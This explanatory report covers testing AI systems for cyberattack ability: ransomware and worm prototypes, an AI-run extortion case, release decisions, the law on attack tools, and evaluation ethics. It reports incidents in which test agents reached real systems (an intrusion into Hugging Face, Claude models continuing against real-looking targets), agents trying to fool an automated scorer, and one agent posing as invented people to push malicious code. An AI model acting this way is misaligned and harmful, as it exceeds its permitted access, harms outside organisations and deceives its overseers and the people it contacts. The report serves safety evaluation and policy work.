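A standard range is less suitable when the danger comes from the attack program itself, as with a worm. Guan and colleagues found no range that met their needs, so they built one. They plan to publish it without the worm, which would let other teams test defences and less dangerous agents on the same network.

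Evaluators could also build the complete system with a harmless payload, which leaves only a mark where the real one would do damage. For example, a version of Ransomware 3.0 could have logged the files it would have encrypted. This would have answered most questions about whether a model can run the attack and how well it makes decisions. Evaluators could test separately whether the model can write encryption code, since that is an ordinary programming task.

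A harmless payload has two drawbacks. Defenders would not see the traces that real encryption leaves. The model might also be more willing to write a log than to lock somebody's files, so the test could miss refusals. The second drawback matters little for an open-weight model, because an attacker can remove its refusals.

Removing the damaging payload also does not protect against every danger. Someone who steals the system could put a payload back in. A worm that destroys nothing can still take over thousands of machines if it escapes, because the danger lies in its spreading. To make a worm safe, evaluators would have to disable its copying, which is what they want to study.

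Evaluators often need to build only the step that people disagree about. A program can list and encrypt files, but it is less clear whether a language model can tell which ones a victim would pay to get back. Evaluators can test this without writing any malware by giving the model lists of files and checking its choices. In the NYU paper's results for this step, the larger model found 83% of the sensitive files on the personal computer, 78% on the server and 48% on the controller, where many of the important files contained technical settings rather than obviously private information.

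Even a working prototype can contain a substitute for something that a real attacker would have to do. In Guan and colleagues' main experiment, the worm's copies shared a pool of chips that the researchers supplied, so those runs did not show whether the worm could set up its own model on a captured machine. The researchers tested that step separately, and the worm succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

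Building one step of an attack works poorly when experts disagree about how the steps fit together. If two experts agree that a worm can break into machines and copy itself, but disagree about whether it would keep going for a week, building any single step won't settle the question.

### Evidence from real crimes

Evaluators can also learn from attacks that have already happened. ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* describes an attack in late June 2026, ten months after the NYU paper, that the security company Sysdig called the first documented ransomware attack run by a language model. Sysdig named the operator JadePuffer. A person prepared the servers, obtained the first passwords and chose the victim. An AI agent then moved through the victim's systems, encrypted a database and wrote the ransom note. It recovered from one failed login in 31 seconds.

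JadePuffer had some of the same weaknesses as the prototype. It encrypted the data with a random key in a way that meant the victim could not recover it, even by paying. The Bitcoin address in the note often appears as an example in explanatory texts, so the model may have reproduced it from memory. In July, the same operator returned with ENCFORGE, a ready-made ransomware program that the agent downloaded and ran, according to Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026). The operator may have decided that finished encryption code was more reliable than code written during the attack, which would fit the NYU results, but this is only a guess.

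The case also weakens one reason for building such prototypes. In August 2025 it was useful to show that a model could run most of a ransomware attack. After JadePuffer, another demonstration would add little. Defenders can also study the traces of the real attack. Sysdig found that the agent's code contained long explanations of what it was doing, which could help security teams recognise similar attacks.

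*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic sorted almost 14,000 observed actions using a standard catalogue of attack techniques. Of the 832 account holders, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others inside a network.

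This helps evaluators decide what to test. Most of these attackers wanted help with preparation, which a test of isolated programming tasks can partly cover. Far fewer used the model to make decisions inside a victim's network, as the worm and JadePuffer did. That may be changing, as Anthropic rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the period and 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may account for part of the increase.

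They also found that counting techniques was a poor way to identify the most dangerous attackers. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because its scaffold let Claude link the stages of an attack and carry them out. This supports testing whole systems, but the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed, so they cannot replace a measured success rate. The accounts are also not a random sample, because Anthropic chose ones it had enough detail about.

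All of these accounts involved a closed-weight model. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, notes that most documented criminal activity has involved closed models. However, CBS News notes that misuse is easier to detect on a service that the developer runs, so the documented cases don't show that criminals seldom use open models.

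An invented example shows how large this bias could be. Suppose 1,000 criminals use closed models and another 1,000 use open ones. Providers of closed models catch and report 20% of their criminal users, adding 200 cases to the public record. Investigators identify the model in only 1% of the open-weight cases, adding 10. More than 95% of documented cases would then involve closed models, even though criminals used both kinds equally.

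Investigators often fail to identify the model. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* (2026) describes a real attack that used malware a language model had probably written, but IBM could not tell which model. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* analyses an attack on a British school that seemed to be carried out partly by a person and partly by a model. After errors, new commands arrived within 40 to 101 seconds, however much had changed, while moving to a new task took minutes. Baciu could not establish which model the attacker used, whether it ran locally, or even whether a person was copying text back and forth.

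Criminal cases are therefore good evidence that something happens, but a lack of cases is poor evidence that it does not. Cases also come too late to inform the decision to release an open-weight model, because criminals can use the model only after its release.

### Would a prototype change a release decision?

Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a new model. The staff call the model dangerous if it would raise a criminal group's chance of success by more than an agreed amount compared with the best open-weight model already available. After testing it on cyber ranges, they think there is a 20% chance it is dangerous. They are considering building working ransomware around it to find out more. The numbers in this example are invented.

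The staff put the harm from publishing a dangerous model at 100 units and the loss from withholding an acceptable one at 40. The expected loss from publishing is 0.20 × 100 = 20 units, and the expected loss from withholding is 0.80 × 40 = 32, so they would publish. They would withhold the model only if the chance that it is dangerous rose above 40 / (100 + 40), or about 29%.

They expect the prototype to work 90% of the time if the model is dangerous. But it would also work 60% of the time if the model is acceptable, because criminals can already do much of this with existing models. If D means that the model is dangerous and W means that the prototype works, Bayes' rule gives the chance of danger after a success:

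P(D given W) = (0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.18 / 0.66, or about 27%

This is still below 29%, so they would publish the model. If the prototype failed, the chance of danger would drop to about 6%, and they would publish it then too. They would have built a working weapon even though neither result could change their decision.

Now suppose they build the system with a harmless payload and run it many times, first with the new model and then with the best open-weight model already available. They expect a large difference between the two 80% of the time if the new model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is not. A large difference would raise the probability that the new model is dangerous to 67%, and they would withhold it. Otherwise the probability would fall to 5%, and they would publish the model. The test reduces the expected loss from 20 units to 7.2, mainly because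 it measures what the new model adds.

A small change in the guesses can change the answer for the prototype. If it would work with an acceptable model 50% of the time instead of 60%, a success would raise the chance of danger to 31%, just enough to stop the release. But the expected loss would fall only from 20 units to 18. A 2% chance that the prototype leaks and does 100 units of harm would cancel that benefit, even before counting the cost of building it.

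A prototype would be much more informative if its success were surprising. If it had only a 10% chance of working with an acceptable model, a success would raise the chance of danger to 69%. The success of an AI-driven worm might have been that surprising before Guan and colleagues built theirs. Even with a harmless payload, such a worm would not have been safe to release outside a laboratory. A prototype's result can affect the decision to release a model only if the test happens while the weights are still private. Outside researchers such as the NYU team usually have to wait until the weights are public, so the developer would have to build the prototype itself or give a trusted team early access.

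## What does the law allow evaluators to build and test?

Anyone who builds an attack system to test a model has to comply with laws on computer crime, exports, contracts and weapons. Suppose, for example, that a university team in Boston, with partners in Leeds and Munich, wants to measure how far an automated system can get into a company network. The team plans to combine an open-weight model whose refusals it has removed, a closed model it uses through the provider's service, and ordinary security tools such as network scanners.

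### Attacking machines the team controls

The team first runs the system against 30 virtual machines on the university's own servers. Computer crime laws mainly punish access without permission, so this step is lawful in all three places if the university agrees. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), covers people who access a computer "without authorization" or go beyond the access they have. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to seek access that one knows is unauthorised. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish intentional access without right, at least when the intruder gets past a security measure.

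If the team rents servers instead, it must also check the rental company's terms, which may ban attack traffic even between a customer's own machines. Removing refusals from a downloaded model raises no access problem, because the team is changing a file on its own computer.

### Reaching somebody else's machine

Now suppose a faulty setting leaves the practice network connected to the internet, and the agent breaks into a hospital's server, much as agents reached real systems during tests by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. In the United States, criminal liability would depend heavily on what the team knew. Under *9-48.000*, the part of the Department of Justice's manual that covers the CFAA, prosecutors should be ready to prove that defendants knew the facts that made their access unauthorised.

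Lawyers disagree about whether an escaped agent could meet that standard. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, who would not use the current CFAA for such cases. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, replies that after several such incidents a company can no longer say it did not know what its agents might do.

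*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that recklessness might be enough. It cites a clause of the CFAA that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". But recklessness in that clause applies to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. The paper also cites the 1991 appeal of Robert Morris, in which the court upheld his conviction after his worm spread through university and military computers without further direction from him. But Morris released his worm onto the internet on purpose, while the Boston team was trying to keep its agent contained. No court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

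The hospital could also bring a civil claim under the CFAA. Cohen and colleagues advise companies that run tests with reduced safeguards to record the risk assessment, the containment measures and the names of those who approved the test, since this can help rebut a claim of recklessness. The team has had more reason to keep such a record since June 2026, when Executive Order 14409 directed the Attorney General to prioritise cases in which people use AI to access computers illegally. The order makes an investigation more likely but does not change the definition of the crime.

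Under section 3 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act, a person who recklessly disrupts a computer can be guilty only if they knew the act was unauthorised. The EU directive covers intentional conduct, and member states may pass broader laws.

### Testing real targets on purpose

A practice network may lack the defences of a real one, so the team might want to test its system on outside companies' networks without asking them. In May 2022 the Department of Justice for the first time directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must also take care to avoid harm and use what they learn primarily to make that kind of device or service safer.

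The Boston team might not meet this definition, because if it breaks into a company's server to find out how capable a language model is, it would be using the company's flaw only to measure the model. The policy also gives researchers no right they can enforce in court, and it does not bind state prosecutors or stop the company from suing.

Since August 2026, a US government programme has allowed private firms to attack foreign cybercriminals, but it would not help the team. According to Mondaq's *License To Hack*, officials from two departments must approve each operation in writing, and a firm may have to put up at least $1 million as security. Participating firms still have no protection from civil claims for collateral damage.

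The UK has no statutory defence for good-faith security research. The government promised one in December 2025 and announced a reform of the Act in May 2026, but The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports that the planned defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems and would require researchers to stop as soon as they found a flaw. The Leeds partner therefore could not rely on it to test whether the system can exploit a flaw, which is the purpose of the project.

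The reported plan would also protect only British nationals with a particular accreditation, which about 300 people hold, and only for tests they carry out personally. It did not address whether a test by an AI agent would count. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal. In July, the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill* still described the National Security Bill, which is supposed to contain the reform, as forthcoming.

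Legal protection for researchers varies by country in the EU. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK '26* (2026) describes a 2025 Portuguese law that exempts good-faith researchers who look only for vulnerabilities, report them immediately and avoid harmful methods such as installing malware. They must also delete any data they obtained no later than ten days after the vulnerability is fixed. An automated intrusion system that installs its own software on a victim's machine would probably break these conditions.

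The same article, citing the CyberUp Campaign, lists Germany among the countries that already protect researchers, but German computer scientists disagree. In *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, an August white paper from the country's informatics society, Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026) still called for changes to the criminal law. A 2024 government draft would have exempted some research, but it lapsed when the coalition collapsed. The Munich partner should therefore get permission from the owner of every target.

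### Making and sharing the tool

An evaluation team can commit an offence without attacking anyone, because some countries also punish making or supplying attack tools. The table lists the main rules.

| Place | Main rule | When making or sharing a tool is a crime |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No general federal ban on hacking tools | When it forms part of another offence, such as conspiring in or assisting an intrusion |
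| United Kingdom | Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act | Making or adapting a tool with the intention that someone commit a computer offence with it, or supplying it in the belief that someone is likely to |
| European Union | Article 7 of the 2013 directive | Making or distributing a program designed mainly for computer offences, with the intention that someone commit one with it |
| Germany | Section 202c of the Criminal Code | Preparing an intrusion by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is such an offence |

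Section 3A covers any program or data in electronic form, which would include both the scaffold and the modified weights. Building them for use on the team's own network is lawful, since nobody intends an offence. Publishing them is riskier. The Leeds partner would commit the supply offence by posting the working system online if the partner believed criminals were likely to use it, even while hoping they wouldn't.

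The belief must be that misuse is likely, not merely possible. Crown Prosecution Service guidance tells prosecutors to consider, among other things, whether a tool has wide legitimate use and whether its makers developed it solely for crime. Both factors would favour the makers of a general network scanner. The first would count against the makers of a complete ransomware program, who would also need good evidence that they didn't develop it solely for crime.

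Germany's section 202c alarmed security researchers when it came into force in 2007, because attackers can also use many ordinary testing tools. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the section covers only programs developed or modified in order to commit offences, which excludes dual-use tools. The criminal purpose must be visible in the program itself or in how its makers present it.

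The team therefore has a legal reason to use a harmless payload, such as one that only records which files it could have encrypted. That looks like a measuring tool, while a system that encrypts the files and demands money looks like preparation for a crime. This is also a reason to keep the most dangerous code private, as both Raz and colleagues and Guan and colleagues did with their prototypes.

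### Sending it abroad

When Boston sends the system to Munich, export controls may apply. About 40 countries coordinate their controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which added controls related to "intrusion software" in 2013. This is software specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then to extract or change data or make the computer run outside instructions. The controls cover products that generate, command or deliver intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. An automated attack system could well be one of those products.

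US rules for these products took effect in March 2022, with an exception that allows most exports to private recipients in friendly countries. A Boston researcher could probably rely on that exception to send a system to a university partner in Munich, but not if the researcher had reason to know that someone would use it on computers without the owners' permission. Showing controlled source code to a foreign student in Boston can also count as an export. The EU and the UK have the same entry on their control lists.

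These controls generally do not cover software that is freely available to the public. A team may therefore need a licence to send the system to one trusted colleague abroad but not to post it for everyone, even though posting it is less safe and creates the greatest risk under section 3A. US rules also exempt the results of basic research that the researchers intend to publish, but a team that plans to keep its code secret may find this exemption hard to use.

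Access to a closed model can also depend on export controls. Mondaq's *Your AI Vendor's Export License Just Became A National Security Liability* reports that in summer 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a directive on foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled access for nearly three weeks, until the department lifted the restrictions. The shutdown would have stopped a team's work on a system built around either model, but would not have affected an open-weight model running on the team's own server.

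### What the closed provider can forbid

Evaluators who use the closed model must also accept the provider's terms, which commonly ban malware development and unauthorised hacking and let the provider suspend an account. Some providers make exceptions for approved researchers. Mondaq reports that Ian Carroll, working within Anthropic's programme for verified security researchers, used Claude Opus 4.7 to find a flaw that gave him administrator access at the company that handles ticketing for most major US music festivals. Carroll reported the flaw, and the company fixed it within 24 hours. But Anthropic can only approve what a researcher asks Claude to do, so permission to enter the ticket company's systems would have to come from that company.

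Under Department of Justice policy, breaking a public website's terms is not enough for a federal hacking charge. But if the provider clearly withdraws the team's permission in writing, prosecutors will treat any later access as unauthorised. In a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, a federal judge found "strong evidence" that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act had been violated. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Wargames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap*, Perplexity had kept using Amazon's systems after a cease-and-desist letter and had evaded technical blocks. An appeals court suspended the resulting injunction while it considered the case.

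This limits what the team can learn about safeguards. For example, they may want to test how well a monitor like the one Brown and colleagues tested works against an attacker who keeps opening new accounts. Researchers who open new accounts after a provider has banned them take a legal risk that a criminal would ignore. They can avoid that risk only by getting the provider's agreement or by simulating the accounts on a model they run themselves.

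The law is also unsettled on whether manipulating an AI model with a prompt can itself be a computer crime. A law review author writing in Lawfare argues that it can be one under the CFAA, but accepts that some manipulation may be legitimate security research. A court would have to decide whether getting a model to answer a request it should have refused counts as gaining access to anything.

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act also creates legal doubt for researchers, because it forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and researchers asked for one for red-teaming generative AI, which means attacking a model to find its faults. The Librarian refused in October 2024, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights.

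The Register reasoned that the obstacles researchers had described, such as account suspensions and providers' terms, mostly did not come from section 1201, so an exemption would not have removed them. She did not find that red-teaming breaks copyright law. Exemptions for software security research remain, and the Justice Department's 2022 policy takes its definition of good faith from that field.

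*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies voluntarily make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not take legal action over good-faith research that follows established rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close researchers' accounts for such work. The paper also insists that the company should not be the only judge of good faith, because it has an interest in rejecting embarrassing research.

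Parts of this idea have spread. Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, describes a voluntary framework from January 2026 that covers research on AI safety as well as conventional security. Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, make a stronger commitment. They promise not to retaliate legally or technically against the independent evaluators they give access to, if the evaluators meet conditions such as not endangering others. None of these promises binds a prosecutor or the owner of a machine that an agent breaks into by mistake.

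The only terms that come with an open-weight model are those of its licence. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, and both licences allow almost any use or modification. Meta's Llama licences forbid some uses, including the creation of malicious code. A researcher who builds ransomware with Llama could therefore face a claim for breach of the licence, although Meta can't monitor the work or disable the researcher's copy.

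The rules on access therefore push outside researchers towards open models, and the NYU ransomware team used only those. This suits research on what open weights alone make possible, but it is a problem for research on composed systems, because a criminal with a stolen credit card can add a closed model that a careful university may have to leave out. Some studies have included closed models by sending them only harmless requests or using proxy tasks, and the Boston team could do the same.

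### Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

Consent settled most of the questions about hacking, because the owner of a computer can agree to an attack on it. Consent would not help if the team wanted to extend the project to biological weapons, because nobody can give a university permission to make one.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing or possessing biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, or any equipment designed to deliver them as weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has similar rules for toxic chemicals. The US, the UK and the EU's member states have written both treaties into their criminal law, with sentences of up to life imprisonment in the US and the UK.

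The bans allow peaceful and protective work. For example, a licensed laboratory may handle a dangerous pathogen to develop a vaccine, and a small quantity of a nerve agent may be lawful for testing protective equipment. But a team that made a usable weapon to see whether a model's instructions worked could hardly call that protective. Evaluators can avoid this problem by using harmless stand-ins, as Hong and colleagues did in their laboratory trial.

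Tests that produce only text carry much less legal risk, but still some. In the UK, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Parliament made clear in 2019 that academic research can be such an excuse, so the Leeds partner would want to document the research purpose and restrict access to the model's answers.

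Nuclear weapons are a special case in the United States because the Atomic Energy Act treats information about their design as "Restricted Data" wherever it comes from. A private evaluator who writes an accurate answer key may therefore create a restricted document. Courts have never fully settled how far this rule extends. In 1979 the government won an injunction to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. A university has little prospect of lawfully grading detailed answers on this subject by itself. Government laboratories can do it, and they don't need the developer's help when a model's weights are open.

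### Does anyone have to run these tests?

No law in the three places would have required the Boston team to do its project, but some developers must test their own models. The strongest rule is Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2025. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the Act's other duties, but not from Article 55.

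The code of practice explains how a developer can comply with Article 55. The risks that developers must always consider include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and cyberattacks. The code also calls for elicitation that matches what realistic attackers could do, which for an open-weight model should include further training and scaffolds. This comes close to requiring tests of composed systems, but the code does not require developers to build a working weapon, and it does not exempt them from criminal law if they do. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it meets Article 55.

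The duty depends on identifying which models are dangerous, and the Act starts from computing power. It presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. DeepSeek R1 is built on a model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

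R1 was therefore at about a third of the threshold, even though OpenAI considered it a leading open-weight rival when testing gpt-oss. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, but someone first has to notice that the model is dangerous. Many newer open-weight models are much larger and more likely to qualify.

California's threshold is ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law lets each developer choose its tests, so it mainly enforces developers' own promises. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to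 resemble California's law, is due to take effect in January 2027.

Federal law imposes no comparable duty. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* notes that the government testing set up by the June 2026 executive order depends on developers volunteering their models. The UK has no such duty either, and SCL's *King’s Speech 2026* (2026) found no dedicated AI bill in the government's programme. In October, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the latest plans placed no obligation on AI developers. According to Miller in *Cyber security*, a clause on AI agents in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill concerns information about past incidents.

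People who modify an open-weight model after its release are mostly exempt from even the European duty. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, they take on a developer's obligations only if their changes use more than about a third of the computing power of the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is 3.3 × 10²⁴. The experiment by Wei and colleagues had a budget of eight hours on one chip, which is roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ operations if the chip performs 10¹⁵ a second. That is about 100,000 times below the threshold. Somebody could remove a model's refusals, give it much better hacking skills and publish the result without any obligation under the AI Act to test it.

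## What ethical and reputational limits apply, and how do they affect the measurements?

An evaluator can have permission for every planned step of a test and still harm people who never agreed to take part. This happened several times in the summer of 2026, when AI agents left their practice targets and attacked real organisations. The agents ran on closed models, but anyone who tests an open-weight model with its refusals removed runs the same risk.

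### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI measured how well its models could build exploits, using the ExploitGym tasks on which Z.ai later tested GLM-5.3. To see the models' full ability, it switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. The agents had no direct internet access and could fetch software only through an internal package server.

According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents used a previously unknown flaw in that server to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. They ran their own code on 41 production machines, gained administrator access to a computer cluster, and took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the site's public models or datasets, but the company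 had to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

The set-up had several faults. The package server did not keep the agents apart, so they could leave messages for one another. Many tasks may also have been impossible. In OpenAI's version of the test, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among these. An alert on 27 June led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run that was misusing the server, and they decided not to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator control of the server. They rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

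OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI had said that the agents were looking for the test's solutions, but the researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. In either case, these runs no longer measured what the test was designed to measure.

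OpenAI has removed the package server from its test environment and shut down the internal model that did most of the damage. High-risk tests now run in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. Monitors read the models' reasoning and can alert staff at any hour. OpenAI believes this monitoring would have given it more than a day's warning. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that stricter controls would slow its research.

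### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into real systems while working on capture-the-flag tasks built by Irregular.

| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target looked real |
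|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional target, including credentials and several hundred rows of data | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran a malicious package it had published, one of them a security company's scanner | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped |

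Anthropic had told these models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open, so none of them had to break out of anything. The instructions did not limit where the models could look for the flag, and nobody was watching the runs closely enough to notice. The two victims Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed either. A few days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website during tests at Irregular, also because of a misconfigured connection and a coincidence of names.

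Anthropic paused its hacking tests and wrote new rules for itself and its outside testers. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), test environments should have no internet access by default, and testers should confirm that every task has a solution. Testers should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a description of the environment may turn out to be false. A monitor should end any run that goes outside its scope.

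In September Anthropic corrected its first account. It reported a fourth incident, from January, in a set of runs that its first search had missed, and withdrew its claim that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its run and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection.

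### Realism against containment

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident, but it had given the agents internet access deliberately. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers did this because human attackers can go online. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it posed as several invented people to urge the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

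GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have been among the 43 that used Mythos 5, a rate of 21%. The six runs in Anthropic's first search amount to about one in 23,500. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since Anthropic's search covered many kinds of test, and some of AISI's agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Even at the lower rate, an evaluator who ran 10,000 tests would have about a 35% chance of at least one such incident, if the runs were independent. METR (2026), however, found no evidence in an initial scan that agents had hacked outsiders during its own tests.

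AISI now requires testers to justify internet access in each case. How much the results change without access depends on the task and the model. Web search rarely helped gpt-oss with hacking, so cutting its connection would have changed little, but newer models probably use search better. An isolated test also can't show whether an agent could persuade a real person to give it access to a system, and many real attacks begin that way.

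Restoring a model's safeguards would make tests safer, but the tests would no longer estimate the worst case. OpenAI found that its agents were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they had the instructions and software from its commercial products. A criminal with an open-weight model would leave those out, so evaluators have to leave them out too. They therefore have to put the limits in the network around the model, where the agent can't remove them and they affect how it works the least.

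### What to publish

Evaluators who get a worrying result have to decide how much to reveal. Details let other researchers check the claim, but they can also save an attacker work.

OpenAI never released the weights of the gpt-oss version that it trained to be dangerous, and it described the training only in general terms. This prevents attackers from using the results of an expensive training run, but outsiders also can't repeat the tests on the same model. If another team fine-tunes gpt-oss and gets higher scores, it can't easily tell whether its training was better or OpenAI's tests were harder.

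Flaws in ordinary software are easier to handle, because the finder can report a flaw privately to the maker and publish once it is fixed. Anthropic does this with flaws that its models find. OpenAI reported the flaws in the package server to its developer, JFrog, and helped check the fixes.

Delaying publication of a software flaw helps because the details are less useful to attackers once people have installed the fix. No such fix exists for a better scaffold or a cheaper way to remove refusals, so waiting 90 days, a common deadline in software security, would make publishing these methods little safer. An evaluator can publish the result, the cost and its assumptions about the attacker, and show the method only to reviewers it trusts.

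Developers sometimes withhold details for reasons other than danger. Anthropic published a transcript of the Mythos 5 incident but withheld other transcripts to protect the victims. OpenAI allowed Wijk and colleagues only thirty verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, to protect its intellectual property. Readers can't tell from an omission why it was made, so evaluators should state the reason for each one.

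### When people are the targets

To measure how well AI can deceive people, researchers have to test it on them. In 2024 Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues tested phishing emails, which trick the recipient into clicking a link, on 101 volunteers. For one group, an AI system looked up each person and wrote a personal message. Of the people in this group, 54% clicked, the same share as for emails written by human experts. A generic message got 12%. Each group had only about 25 people, so the margin of error on the 54% figures is about 20 points. The links were harmless. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study, but the researchers did not tell them beforehand that it was about phishing.

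Consent may have affected the result. People who have joined a study expect messages from strangers, which may make them more likely to click or more suspicious than usual. A click is also only the first step in most attacks. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that the AI system could match human experts under the same conditions than it does about how many people the system would fool outside a study.

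US rules let an ethics board waive full consent if the risk is minimal, the study would not be feasible without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Researchers must usually explain any deception to participants afterwards. These conditions allow sending participants a harmless link but would rule out, for example, stealing their real passwords.

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a persuasion experiment on people without their consent. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used several models, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, to post more than 1,700 comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some comments were written as if by a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The researchers reported in a draft paper that the models persuaded people three to six times as often as human commenters did.

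The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. After the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action, the university formally warned the project's leader, and the researchers decided not to publish. Their test was more realistic than one with volunteers, but without a published paper and data, other researchers can't properly check the result.

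Approval from an ethics board may not be enough. In 2021, University of Minnesota researchers withdrew a paper that a leading security conference had accepted. They had sent deliberately flawed code to the maintainers of the Linux operating system to see whether anyone would notice. The university's board had decided this was not research on people, but the maintainers felt the team had experimented on them. Leading security conferences now ask authors to address ethical risks, and reviewers can reject a paper even if a board approved the work.

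AISI's agent also tried to get bad code past a maintainer. Nobody had planned that experiment, so no review board could have assessed it beforehand. Evaluators who give an agent internet access would do well to treat anyone it might contact as a possible participant, and to consult a board about them before the test.

### What a bad reputation costs

Outsiders have mistaken evaluators' work for crime, as ESET did with the NYU ransomware. Hugging Face reported the July break-in to law enforcement (the FBI, according to The Decoder) before it knew that the break-in came from a test.

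Researchers have also lost access to the systems they study. After the Linux experiment, a senior maintainer banned contributions from everyone at the University of Minnesota, including people who had no part in the experiment. AI companies have suspended researchers' accounts, which was one reason for the safe-harbour proposals.

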